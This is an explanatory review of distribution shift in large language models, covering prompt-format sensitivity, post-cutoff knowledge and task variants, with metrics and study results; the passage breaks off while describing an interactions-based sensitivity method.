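# Prompt sensitivity, training cutoffs and unfamiliar tasks as distribution shift in large language models

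## What the 2021 paper asked for and how it applies to language models

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous sample of writing, much of it from the web. Its developers stop collecting that sample at a date called the training cutoff. The model then stays fixed while people use it for months or years, asking questions nobody foresaw, worded however they like. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. It is an old problem in machine learning, and it matters because accuracy measured before release can be a poor guide to accuracy afterwards.

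*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) begins with robustness, the ability to keep working in unusual or hostile conditions, and gives examples from roads and financial markets. Other researchers have since applied the same vocabulary to three weaknesses of language models. Their accuracy changes with the wording or layout of the prompt, they make mistakes about events after their training cutoff, and they sometimes fail on an altered version of a problem that they solve in its familiar form. Whether these weaknesses are the robustness problem described in 2021 or a different and smaller one depends partly on what the paper asked for.

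### Natural and adversarial shift

Suppose a mail provider trains a spam filter on last year's messages, each labeled by whether the customer kept it or marked it as junk. The training distribution is the pattern those messages come from, meaning which kinds arrive, how often, and with which label. Later, a new courier firm starts sending delivery notices in a layout that wasn't in the training data, and the filter marks them as spam. This shift is natural because nobody intended it. If a spammer tries one misspelling after another until his message gets through, the shift is adversarial because he was searching for an input on which the filter fails.

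*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formulas for two kinds of robustness. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for the right answer and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Adversarial robustness means keeping E[max ℓ(f(x + δ), y)] small, where the maximum runs over all changes δ up to some size ε. In effect, an opponent picks the worst permitted change to each input, and the resulting losses are averaged. Robustness to natural shift means keeping E[ℓ(f(x), y)] small on average over a family of possible environments, with no opponent. A test of prompt wordings can likewise report either a model's average over ten reasonable wordings or its result on the worst of the ten, and the two can differ widely.

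Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used a stricter definition, reserving "natural" for unmodified images and calling anything a researcher had edited "synthetic". By that rule, even a harmless rewording of an exam question is synthetic. The distinction mattered in their data because robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. They studied image classifiers from 2020, however, so the result may not carry over to text.

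The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts shifts by which part of the data changes. In a label shift, the mix of answers changes but each type of item looks the same as before, as when more spam arrives but it is the same sort of spam. In a concept shift, the problem itself changes, as when customers start marking as junk a newsletter they used to want. The courier's notices are a covariate shift, because the inputs look unfamiliar but the rule for sorting them stays the same.

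### Long tails, stop signs and "wild" shifts

Hendrycks and colleagues split robustness into two parts, one about adversaries and one (section 2.1) about "Black Swans" and tail risks, which are rare events with very large consequences. They opened section 2.1 with the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market conditions, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Their other main example is stop signs, which can be tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel. A self-driving car should also ignore some stop signs, such as one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each of these cases is rare, but there are many of them, and a mistake on any one can cause a crash.

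The 2021 paper's most important claim for language models is that massive datasets are not enough. It reports that models trained on Internet data and petabytes of driving data were still not robust to unusual road scenes. The only support is a citation to a 2021 Tesla presentation, so this is better read as a report from practice than as a measurement. The same section grants that data and parameter count largely shape the performance of many systems, and it recommends unusual data, including simulated data, because experience with strange situations makes a system more robust. It does not rule out that a much larger dataset with more unusual examples would be enough.

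The 2021 paper asked for benchmarks with new, unusual and extreme shifts, including some that humans find hard. It aimed for more than human-level robustness because people had coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. It favoured "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, over "mild" ones. It set no threshold, but a test on which every good model loses only a point or two would presumably be too mild. It also asked researchers to look beyond classification and study "competent errors", in which an agent skilfully carries out the wrong routine. For example, a digital assistant that knows how to pay for flights with a credit card might book one to the wrong city. Since developers can't anticipate everything during training, models would also have to adapt to a changing world and improve from new experience.

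### How prompts and cutoffs entered the picture

Section 2.1 mentions neither prompt wording nor training cutoffs, so reading it as a statement about them is a later interpretation. Both appear elsewhere in the paper, in other roles. Prompt wording comes up in a passage about hidden capabilities, which describes how users of an image-and-text model found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request markedly improved the pictures. The concern there is that careful prompting might one day unlock something dangerous. The paper also calls for tests that catch a model contradicting itself, but discusses them under honesty. A data cutoff appears in a proposal for forecasting tools, as a deliberate part of an experiment that gives the system only the data from before a pivotal historical event and checks whether it predicts the event.

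*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) seems to be the earliest work to connect the list with prompted language models. It took its framework from the 2021 list and translated "withstanding hazards" as generalizability. People usually gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, a few worked examples in the prompt, and the paper tested what happens when the test questions come from a different domain than the examples. On a collection of reading-comprehension tasks, GPT-3 scored 77.2 on the target domains whether the examples came from the original domains or the target domains. The paper also used Contrast Sets, in which experts edit a question just enough to change its correct answer. GPT-3 fell from 85.5% to 80.0%, while RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained for the specific task, fell from 86.1% to 71.1%. The paper placed outdated knowledge under factuality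 rather than generalizability.

Several months before the list appeared, Lazaridou and colleagues had already treated the passage of time as a generalization problem in *Mind the Gap* (2021). They found that language models get worse at predicting text as it moves past their training period, and criticized most benchmarks for not splitting their data by date. The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which the list cites, counted temporal drift among the challenges likely to persist. In February 2023, Wang, Hu and colleagues set out to test ChatGPT on data it could not have seen. Its training text reportedly ran to 2021, so they used product reviews and medical cases from datasets released in 2022, justifying the choice by "temporal distribution shift". They admitted that this was a makeshift. They had no matching set of older reviews or cases, so nobody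 can tell from their scores how much of the difficulty came from the passage of time.

Four months later Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, grouped changes of style and events after the training cutoff under out-of-distribution robustness. Hendrycks was a coauthor, which gives this reading some weight. To test style, they took 872 sentences from a sentiment-analysis test and rewrote them with misspellings, as tweets, or in the manner of Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry. To test knowledge, they compared answers to 855 news questions from 2020 with answers to 263 from January to March 2023, after the models' training data ended. They used the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are now dated. On the most heavily altered Bible-style version, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 83.1% and GPT-3.5's from 88.7% to 63.1%. Some of that loss may come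 from the paraphrasing software, which strays further from the original wording at that setting. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, still uses 9,592 of these rewritten sentences as its measure of out-of-distribution robustness.

In all of this work, it is hard to tell what counts as outside the distribution of a model trained on much of the web. Wang, Chen and colleagues had no access to the training data and assumed that Biblical English was rarer in it than tweets. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch, letter by letter, on short machine-written stories that should contain no typos. The researchers then insert typos, so they know that the shift is real, but their setup is much simpler than a large language model trained on web text.

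Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tried to measure the shift in real use, which they say earlier evaluations had assumed without measuring. From a million recorded chatbot queries they built 192 pairings of training prompts with later, or otherwise different, test prompts. They fine-tuned 81 small models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and compared each with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts like those in the test. GPT-4o judged the answers. The models trained on mismatched prompts lost 73% of comparisons on average, and 88% when the test prompts came from a different group of users. These figures are shares of comparisons lost, perhaps often by small margins, and not drops in accuracy. Prompts differed much more between places than between months, with average scores of 0.05 and 0.54 on MAUVE,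 a similarity measure that nears 0 as two sets of text diverge. The study isolates the effect of fine-tuning data, though, and very large general-purpose models may behave differently.

### One scheme for the three forms

The three weaknesses fit together once one asks what has changed and what the right answer does in response.

| Form | What changes | The right answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
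| Prompt sensitivity | Wording or layout of the question | Stays the same | An exam question with its options numbered 1 to 4 where they used to be lettered |
| Temporal drift | Facts, language and tasks in the world | May change, or may not have existed before the cutoff | "Who is the prime minister?", two years on |
| Task variant | The numbers, rules or conditions of the problem | Usually changes, and needs working out afresh | A river-crossing puzzle in which the boat now holds everybody |

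Two of the rows match a distinction in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmarking project. Its invariance tests check whether a model's answer stays the same under edits that keep the meaning. Its equivariance tests check how the model responds to edits that change the meaning, and these proved much harder to build because someone has to supply a new correct answer each time. The two goals also conflict, since a model that goes by the gist of a question and ignores the details will pass the invariance tests but fail the equivariance tests.

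The stop sign examples in the 2021 paper include both kinds of shift. A tilted sign looks different and still means stop, while a sign on a shirt looks like a stop sign but does not mean stop. These examples are probably the best argument that the later reading is fair to the original. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) also gives direct evidence that a change in prompt wording can be a distribution shift in the strict sense, where we know which wordings were in training and which were not. Researchers asked 36 graduate students to write instructions for 75 tasks and compared them with instructions the models had met in training. The unfamiliar wordings consistently lowered performance. The comparison is unusually clean, though it covers the instruction-following models of the time (Flan, Alpaca and T0).

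Temporal drift is the least clear-cut row because several things change at once. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that once signaled a negative opinion and later became slang for something good, so the same input now has a different meaning. In *Time Waits for No One!* (2021), Luu and colleagues distinguished change in language from change in the task, but concluded that the two are hard to disentangle and did not try to do so.

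None of the three forms tests the highest-stakes concerns that Hendrycks and colleagues raised in section 2.1, which are rare, extreme events and competent errors. Rewordings come from ordinary usage, and post-cutoff quizzes draw on ordinary news (CNN and USA Today, in the case of *DecodingTrust*), so a model could do well on all three forms and still behave terribly in something like the Flash Crash. Quiz questions also don't require a model to act, and an assistant that books the wrong flight may have every skill that they measure.

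### Four measures, and why they disagree

Spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest across a set of prompts with the same meaning. Drop is accuracy on the original inputs minus accuracy on the shifted ones, in percentage points. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right under every version tested. Error ratio is the error rate after the shift divided by the error rate before it.

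A model can have zero spread and still have a low worst-case accuracy. For example, if a model answers ten questions in five wordings and misses exactly one question in each wording, a different one each time, it scores 90% on every wording, so its spread is zero. But it answers only five of the ten questions correctly in all five wordings, so its worst-case accuracy is 50%. Both measures also depend on how many wordings the researchers try. Extra wordings can widen a spread but never narrow it, so figures from studies with different numbers of prompts are not comparable.

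Drop and error ratio can lead to different conclusions about whether scale helped. For example, a small, older model A might fall from 70% to 60% accuracy under some shift, while a larger model B falls from 95% to 91%.

| | Model A (70% → 60%) | Model B (95% → 91%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 10 points | 4 points |
| Error rate | 30% → 40% | 5% → 9% |
| Error ratio | 1.33 | 1.8 |

B is much more robust than the other model when measured by the drop in accuracy, but less robust when measured by the error ratio, because its errors nearly doubled. For someone choosing a model today, accuracy after the shift is the better guide, and B's is much higher. But a hospital that hired enough staff to catch B's errors at the advertised rate of 5% would have almost twice as many to catch. The error ratio is also very sensitive to small changes when accuracy is high, since a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the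 error rate.

*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) compares two other measures: the performance drop rate, which is the drop as a fraction of the original accuracy, and Cohen's h, a standard statistic for the distance between two proportions. The drop rate is undefined when the original accuracy is zero, but Cohen's h is not. B is more robust by both measures here, with a drop rate of 4% against 14% and a Cohen's h of 0.16 against 0.21.

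The pattern also appears in real data. When *DecodingTrust* turned its sentences into tweets with the milder paraphrasing setting, GPT-3.5 went from 99 errors to 157 and GPT-4 from 49 to 84. GPT-4's accuracy fell less, by 4.0 points against 6.7, but its errors grew by a larger factor, 1.71 against 1.59. Across the ten rewritings, GPT-4 had the smaller drop every time and the larger error ratio three times. The data therefore support fairly well the claim that the newer model was more robust, but only the accuracy drop supports it in all ten rewritings.

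A small drop in accuracy can also mislead. Taori and colleagues imagined one model that goes from 80% to 75% and another that goes from 90% to 76%, and called the first more robust although it ends up slightly less accurate. Si and colleagues found a real example on HANS, a test on which models score poorly if they rely on word overlap between two sentences. GPT-3 lost 2.3 points and RoBERTa lost 12.0, but RoBERTa still finished ahead, with 77.1% against 75.3%. Taori and colleagues proposed measuring effective robustness, which means fitting a trend line through many ordinary models and counting only the shifted accuracy above what the line predicts from a model's standard accuracy. This works when there are dozens of comparable models to fit.

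After the training cutoff, the drop in accuracy also penalizes a model for declining to answer when it lacks the information. On the *DecodingTrust* news questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 77.4% on the 2020 set to 20.2% on the 2023 set, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 73.5% to 44.5%. By this measure, GPT-4 was about twice as fragile. But it declined to answer 73% of the 2023 questions, against 36% for GPT-3.5, and was right slightly more often when it did answer (74% against 69%). When Wang, Chen and colleagues added an "I don't know" option, GPT-4 was right on 86% of the 2023 questions it chose to answer. However, it also declined more than a third of the 2020 questions, and its accuracy on the 2020 set fell by 17 points.

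## The case that the 2021 concern carried over

Some researchers think language models are still fragile to changes that shouldn't matter, and their best evidence comes from prompt formatting. Changing "Answer:" to "ANSWER:" doesn't change the question or its correct answer, and most people wouldn't notice. If accuracy falls anyway, the failure resembles that of a self-driving car that misses a stop sign because the sign is tilted. Questions about recent news are a less clear test, because a model that declines to answer may be doing the right thing.

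Hendrycks and colleagues were concerned with shifts that cause large losses, and they doubted that massive datasets were enough to prevent them. So defenders of this view need more than a few strange failures. They have to show that formatting choices an ordinary person might make cause large losses, and that bigger models and further training don't remove them. Failures on altered puzzles and arithmetic problems are a separate matter.

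### How FormatSpread works

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built FormatSpread, a tool that measures this sensitivity in "few-shot" prompts. These prompts contain an instruction, one or more worked examples and a new question.

FormatSpread starts from a grammar, a set of rules for building a prompt's layout from parts. The smallest part is a field, which consists of a label (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon) and a slot for the text. Other rules join the fields with a string such as a comma or a line break, and number the options in a multiple-choice question. FormatSpread can then swap the separator, put the labels in capitals, or number the options (I) and (II) instead of (A) and (B). When it renumbers the options, it also edits the instruction to match.

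Two formats count as equivalent only if the same rules produce them and the labels are the same words. "Passage" can become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". This strictness is probably the method's best feature, because a critic can't object that a paraphrase changed the question. The researchers also ruled out some unnatural layouts, such as one with a line break after each label when the fields share a line. They kept the worked examples and their order fixed, since order also has an effect.

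Finding the spread, here the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of the equivalent formats, takes a lot of computation. With 320 formats and 1,000 test questions, a full evaluation takes 320,000 runs of the model for a single task. Sclar and colleagues therefore treated the search as a gambler's problem, in which each format is a slot machine with an unknown payout rate (its accuracy) and testing it on one question is one pull of the lever. A sensible gambler pulls some levers more often than others, so the search tests some formats on more questions than others.

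Their method, Thompson sampling, keeps a running estimate of each format's accuracy in the form of a Beta distribution. This is a probability curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). At the start they set β to 5 and choose α so that the mean equals the accuracy of the task's original format. If that accuracy is 60%, α is 7.5. The search then repeats three steps:

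1. Draw one random number from each format's distribution.
2. Take the format with the highest number and test it on a batch of questions that it has not yet faced.
3. Add the number of right answers to that format's α and the number of wrong answers to its β.

Suppose the chosen format gets 16 out of 20 right. Its α becomes 23.5, its β becomes 9, and its mean rises to 72%. Formats that do well get more tests, but a format with few tests still has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw. After using half the budget, the search looks for the worst format by picking the lowest draw each time. It keeps the counts from the first half, which already contain a lot of information about the poor formats.

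With a budget of 51,200 runs, this procedure came within 1 point of the true spread on average. Giving every format an equal share of the runs came within 4 points, and another standard method, UCB, came within 11.

### What the search found

The main experiment tested open 2023 models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Sclar and colleagues drew ten formats at random for each task and found a median spread of 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setup. The largest spread, 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, is the figure quoted most often, but the median is a better guide to what a user should expect. Ten formats is a small sample, and testing twenty would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of the tasks.

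They then ran the full search, with 320 formats, on two models that were too expensive to test exhaustively. LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, though they used a compressed version, which may account for some of its sensitivity. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. It was the strongest model in the study and much less sensitive to format than the others, but its spread was still 14.8 points or more on a quarter of the tasks.

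On a task that asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing should get about a quarter right, so 4.3% is too low to be explained by confusion alone. It would fit a model that gives nearly every passage the same rare label.

The good formats were also hard to predict. A format that beat another on one model beat it on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sclar and colleagues also tested chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along about a third of the chains, the same share as if the formats were ordered at random. A developer therefore can't count on improving a prompt by small steps in a promising direction.

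### Paraphrases, worst prompts and a single character

FormatSpread never changes the words of a prompt. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with reworded instructions. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instruction and discarded the faulty paraphrases by hand, leaving roughly 175 to 240 per task. For the other 14, they reused the human-written instructions from *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*.

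Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in a prompt lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46. On one reasoning task, T0pp ranked first of eleven models under one instruction and ninth under another. For 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two valid instructions ranked the models in mostly opposite orders.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, Mizrahi and colleagues tested each instruction on 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. If the instructions for a task were not all tested on the same 100 questions, chance alone would spread the scores of 240 equally good instructions over something like 25 to 30 points. They did run a significance test, and it found a real difference between instructions on 21 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases. Second, the test found a significant difference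 on only 7 of the 14 tasks with human-written paraphrases. This half of the evidence is much less decisive, although these tasks had far fewer instructions each (7 to 12), which made a difference harder to detect.

Both studies vary a template that stays the same for every question in a task, but people who type into a chatbot don't use one. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) therefore reworded whole requests in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 drafted ten paraphrases of each request, and people corrected them. The study recorded each model's best and worst scores across the original request and its ten paraphrases, then averaged the best scores and the worst scores separately over all requests. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 54.86 at its best and 9.38 at its worst, a gap of 45.48 points.

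These scores are win rates, not accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better. The gap is also a harsher measure than spread, because it uses the worst wording for each request, whereas spread uses the single worst format for a whole task. The gap grew from 16 points with two versions to 45 with eleven. Some of that growth probably comes from randomness in the model's answers or the judge's scores, which also affects the best and worst of eleven results. Cao and colleagues found that the standard deviation across wordings did not shrink with scale. It was 13.3 for Llama-2-7B-chat and 15.6 for the 70B version. But the smaller model's average win rate was only 19.5%, and scores that low have less room to vary.

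The most recent of these studies made the smallest change. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 separators, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign, and reported the spread in scores on two benchmarks, MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam across many subjects) and ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions).

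| Model | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | not reported |

The GPT-4o result is the most striking because it is the only one from a leading commercial model, but it depends heavily on one character. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the thirty separators and fell to 33.0% with a question mark. Based on the reported standard deviation of 8.8 points, the question mark accounts for more than half of the variance. The failure is real, but few people would separate their examples with a question mark, so it is a poor estimate of what users encounter.

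Su and colleagues conclude that brittleness does not improve with scale, but their results are more mixed. The 70B Llama had a smaller spread than the 8B one on both benchmarks in the table. Its spread was larger only on a third benchmark, commonsense-QA (40 points against 29.1).

### Why a layout might change the answer

One explanation is that models lean toward certain answers before they take the question into account. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) credits Zhao and colleagues (2021) with identifying three such biases. Models favor the answer that appears most often among the worked examples, the answer nearest the end of the prompt, and answers made of words common in general text.

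A toy calculation illustrates how a prompt's layout could cause a wrong answer. Suppose a model sorts reviews into positive and negative by scoring each answer, and a certain layout adds 1 to the score of "positive". A review that favors "negative" by 3 still comes out negative, but one that favors it by 0.5 comes out positive. The layout therefore doesn't change the answer in clear cases, but it makes the model misclassify borderline negative reviews and may correct its answers on some borderline positive ones. Sadrieh's measurements fit this picture. Across four models, 54% of the variability in individual results came from the interaction between a particular phrasing and a particular example, and a single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for all examples.

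Zhao and colleagues' remedy was to give the model an empty input such as "N/A", note which answers it preferred, and adjust its later predictions to cancel that preference. According to Su and colleagues, this removes only part of the effect, so there must be other causes.

Another candidate is how models represent prompts internally. Sadrieh reports that Aissi and colleagues (2025) found that models group prompts in their hidden states (the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads) more by similar wording than by similar meaning. In the FormatSpread study, Sclar and colleagues found direct evidence of something similar. They trained a small classifier to identify which of ten formats a prompt had used from LLaMA-2-7B's hidden state just before it produced its answer. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks.

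Being able to tell the formats apart is not a defect in itself, since any reader can also tell capitals from lower case. It becomes one if the model's internal trace of the layout affects the answer. There is moderate evidence that it does, since tasks on which the formats were easier to tell apart also tended to have larger spreads (a correlation of 0.42 with one worked example and 0.56 with five). Yet when Cao and colleagues trained a predictor on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-chat to predict which of two paraphrases would get the better answer, it did barely better than chance. So although the layout is easy to detect in the model's internal state, its effect on the answer is hard to predict from that state, at least with this kind of predictor.

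Layout also affects which parts of the prompt influence the output most. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, estimated how much each word contributed to the output in four models of up to 6 billion parameters. The surrounding prompt, including the instruction, had more influence per word than the text the model had to judge. Su and colleagues tested a lookup task, where the model finds an entry in a list and returns the value beside it. Llama-3.1-8B scored from 0% to 95% depending on the separator, and it gave 25% more attention to the correct entry with line breaks than with spaces.

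When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt that named the separator, Llama-3.1-8B's average on commonsense-QA rose from 29.9% to 57.8%, and the 70B version's rose from 52.2% to 77.8%. Part of the problem was apparently that the models could not tell where one example ended and the next began, which seems more like a formatting problem than a deep failure to understand the task.

Training on many phrasings of a task is harder than one would expect, because different phrasings can push the model's parameters in opposite directions. Sadrieh found that at least two phrasings conflicted in this way for 57% of the parameters, and that averaging the updates cancelled about a fifth of the total push. Merging the updates in a way that resolves these conflicts nearly halved the variability of individual results in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. The evidence comes from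 one thesis with four models, but it offers a plausible reason why standard training on paraphrases raises average accuracy without making each answer reliable.

It is harder to settle whether any of this is distribution shift in the 2021 sense. If prompts fail because they are unlike the training data, familiar-looking prompts should do better. Cao and colleagues tested this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. In about 45% of cases, perplexity had little or no correlation with performance. In the rest, prompts with higher perplexity were about as likely to do better as worse. A second measure of familiarity predicted performance no better. Mizrahi and colleagues also treat their work as separate from research on distribution shift, because the item the model has to judge never changes.

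Earlier work, however, found that instructions unlike those in a model's training consistently lowered performance. Perplexity may be a bad proxy for unfamiliarity, because a sentence can be ordinary English and still be an unusual way to phrase a task. Prompt sensitivity probably has the practical effect the 2021 paper worried about, with unfamiliarity as only one of its causes.

### What follows for users and for rankings

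A company that builds a product around one fixed prompt can manage the problem by testing many formats on its own data and keeping the best, which Sclar and colleagues accept as good practice. But a good format for one model is often mediocre for another, so the company has to repeat the work whenever it changes models.

Someone typing a one-off request can't do this, because they have no test questions with known answers. Asking the model doesn't help much either. Cao and colleagues showed models the best and worst wording of the same request and asked which would lead to a better response. Llama-2-70B-chat did best, choosing correctly 58.9% of the time. Having the model rewrite the request itself made the results much worse. Combining the model's predictions across all eleven wordings was the only remedy that worked, raising Llama-2-70B-chat's worst score from 9.4 to 31.4. However, it took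 several times as much computation and scored lower than the best wordings.

A small lead in a benchmark ranking may be due to the prompt format. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B, which is more than five times larger, and also compared LLaMA-2-7B with Falcon-7B. When one model in a pair led by at least 2 points under one format, switching to another format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points about 14% of the time. Larger samples of questions would not necessarily have caught the problem, because both models' leads were statistically significant in 76% of the reversals for the first pair and 47% for the second.

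Su and colleagues showed that they could put any of the three smaller models in their study at the top of the MMLU ranking just by choosing the separator. Published scores may also overstate models' performance generally. In Mizrahi and colleagues' small test of four OpenAI models, the models scored higher with the benchmark's original instruction than with the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases. For the oldest model, davinci, the original instruction scored 21 points higher on average.

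Sclar and colleagues recommend that researchers report a range of scores over plausible formats. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that a developer with a fixed template look at a model's score with its best prompt, and that anyone judging the model in general look at its average score across prompts. Both proposals seem right, and researchers can adopt either without knowing why the sensitivity exists.

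### Where the early evidence runs out

All the models that Sclar, Mizrahi, Cao and Su tested are now about two years old or older, and most were small. Even in that period, some large models varied much less across prompts. In *SCORE* (2025), a set of robustness tests, Llama-3.1 8B scored between 43.1% and 57.1% on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, depending on which of ten prompts was used. The 405B version scored between 74.7% and 77.9%. Large models were not always steadier, though. Mistral Large (123B) had a spread of 13.7 points on the same test, nearly the same as the 8B Llama.

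The two studies with the cleanest designs also rely on few-shot prompts. Many chatbot users supply no examples, so the choice of separator between examples can't affect the answers they get. The results of Mizrahi and Cao suggest that sensitivity persists without examples, but those studies changed the wording, which makes their claim that nothing important changed less secure.

Measured prompt sensitivity also depends on how answers are scored. FormatSpread's main results compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the permitted answers and count the most probable one as its choice. Checking instead whether the model's text begins with the correct answer gave even larger spreads, with medians from 12 to 28 points depending on the model. Much of that extra spread may come from models that wrote something other than one of the permitted answers. The two methods can also disagree about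 which format is better. In the stereotype task, removing the colons greatly improved accuracy when the researchers scored by probability. With what appears to be the same pair of formats, it lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2% when they matched text. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) asks whether prompt sensitivity is a flaw in the models or an artifact of evaluation, and a case like this gives some support to each view.

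Finally, spread measures only the extremes. When Sclar and colleagues tried 500 formats on each of 30 tasks with LLaMA-2-7B, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 4 points on the median task. A user who picks a format without thinking will usually get accuracy within a few points of the average, but will occasionally get a terrible result. That risk is tolerable for a casual question, but much less so for a system that runs the same prompt a million times.

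## The case that scale and training have largely solved it

Someone can accept all of those measurements and still think the problem is mostly solved. On this view, the models of 2023 were fragile because they were trained on too little text and too few kinds of instruction, and because they had to answer without reasoning first. Developers have since changed all three, so a failure in Llama-2 is poor evidence about a model released this autumn.

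Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on what a model trained on. A spam filter that learned from a few thousand emails will misjudge a courier notice in a new layout. A model trained on much of the web has probably met courier notices in hundreds of layouts, so the same message is ordinary to it. Instruction training, in which developers fine-tune a model on many requests paired with good replies, is supposed to make varied prompt wording familiar in the same way. Once a model has seen a task phrased in dozens of ways, "ANSWER:" and "Answer:" should have the same effect. Reasoning training instead rewards a model for writing out intermediate steps that lead to a correct answer, and a model that does this well might work out a rule that appears nowhere in its training data.

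Training on broader data and more phrasings helps only with inputs that resemble something in the training set. Hendrycks and colleagues also worried in 2021 about situations that developers can't anticipate. The case for scale and training in those situations depends almost entirely on models' ability to reason.

### How strongly people put it

The boldest recent statements concern new tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs puzzle tests for AI, called the model a "meaningful step change" in solving novel environments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that its November model controls robots much better than its predecessors, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. He also quotes Alex Albert of Anthropic, who wrote that robotics "will fall to the bitter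 lesson too". The bitter lesson is computer scientist Richard Sutton's term for the way general methods with more computation overtake systems built on human expertise.

None of these people claims that distribution shift is solved, and two of the statements come from companies describing their own products. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tested Fable 5.2 before its release, made a claim almost as strong in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He called the model "almost" a general intelligence and wrote that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors.

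*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) cites earlier work as finding that pretrained transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, are more robust than older kinds. The paper compared ten models and found that pretrained transformers were less robust when part of the data was noisy.

### The argument from data in 2020

The earlier work presumably includes *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) by Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, whose lead author also led the 2021 list. They used seven datasets to train 13 models on one kind of text and test them on another. For example, a model might learn to judge short film reviews by professional critics and then be tested on long reviews by ordinary moviegoers. On a task that scores how similar two sentences are, an LSTM (an older type of network) lost over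 35% of its score on the shifted text, while RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, improved slightly. BERT, another pretrained transformer, learned from telephone transcripts to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 81.4% on similar transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversation.

These models are tiny by today's standards, but the result bears on which part of "scale" helps. Larger versions of BERT and a related model, ALBERT, did not have a smaller drop than the smaller versions. RoBERTa was more robust than the large BERT, and one of the biggest differences was that RoBERTa had pretrained on more data. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because models built on GloVe, an older way of turning words into numbers, were more fragile than BERT even though GloVe drew on roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT on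 about 3 billion. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues suggested diversity of data and the method of pretraining as partial explanations.

The 2020 paper concluded that pretrained transformers were "already moderately robust", with room for improvement. The 2021 list still counted robustness as an open problem, although its lead author had measured the benefits of pretraining a year earlier.

### Splitting a score into interactions

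The broadest recent comparison of prompt sensitivity is *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 50 open models. Qin and colleagues measured how much individual words and groups of words contribute to an answer, and whether those contributions stay the same when the template changes, whereas earlier studies mostly checked whether the answer or the accuracy changed with the prompt.

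The method starts with a score, v = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives the right answer. The score is 0 when p is one half and rises as p increases. The method then masks some of the words and measures how the score changes.

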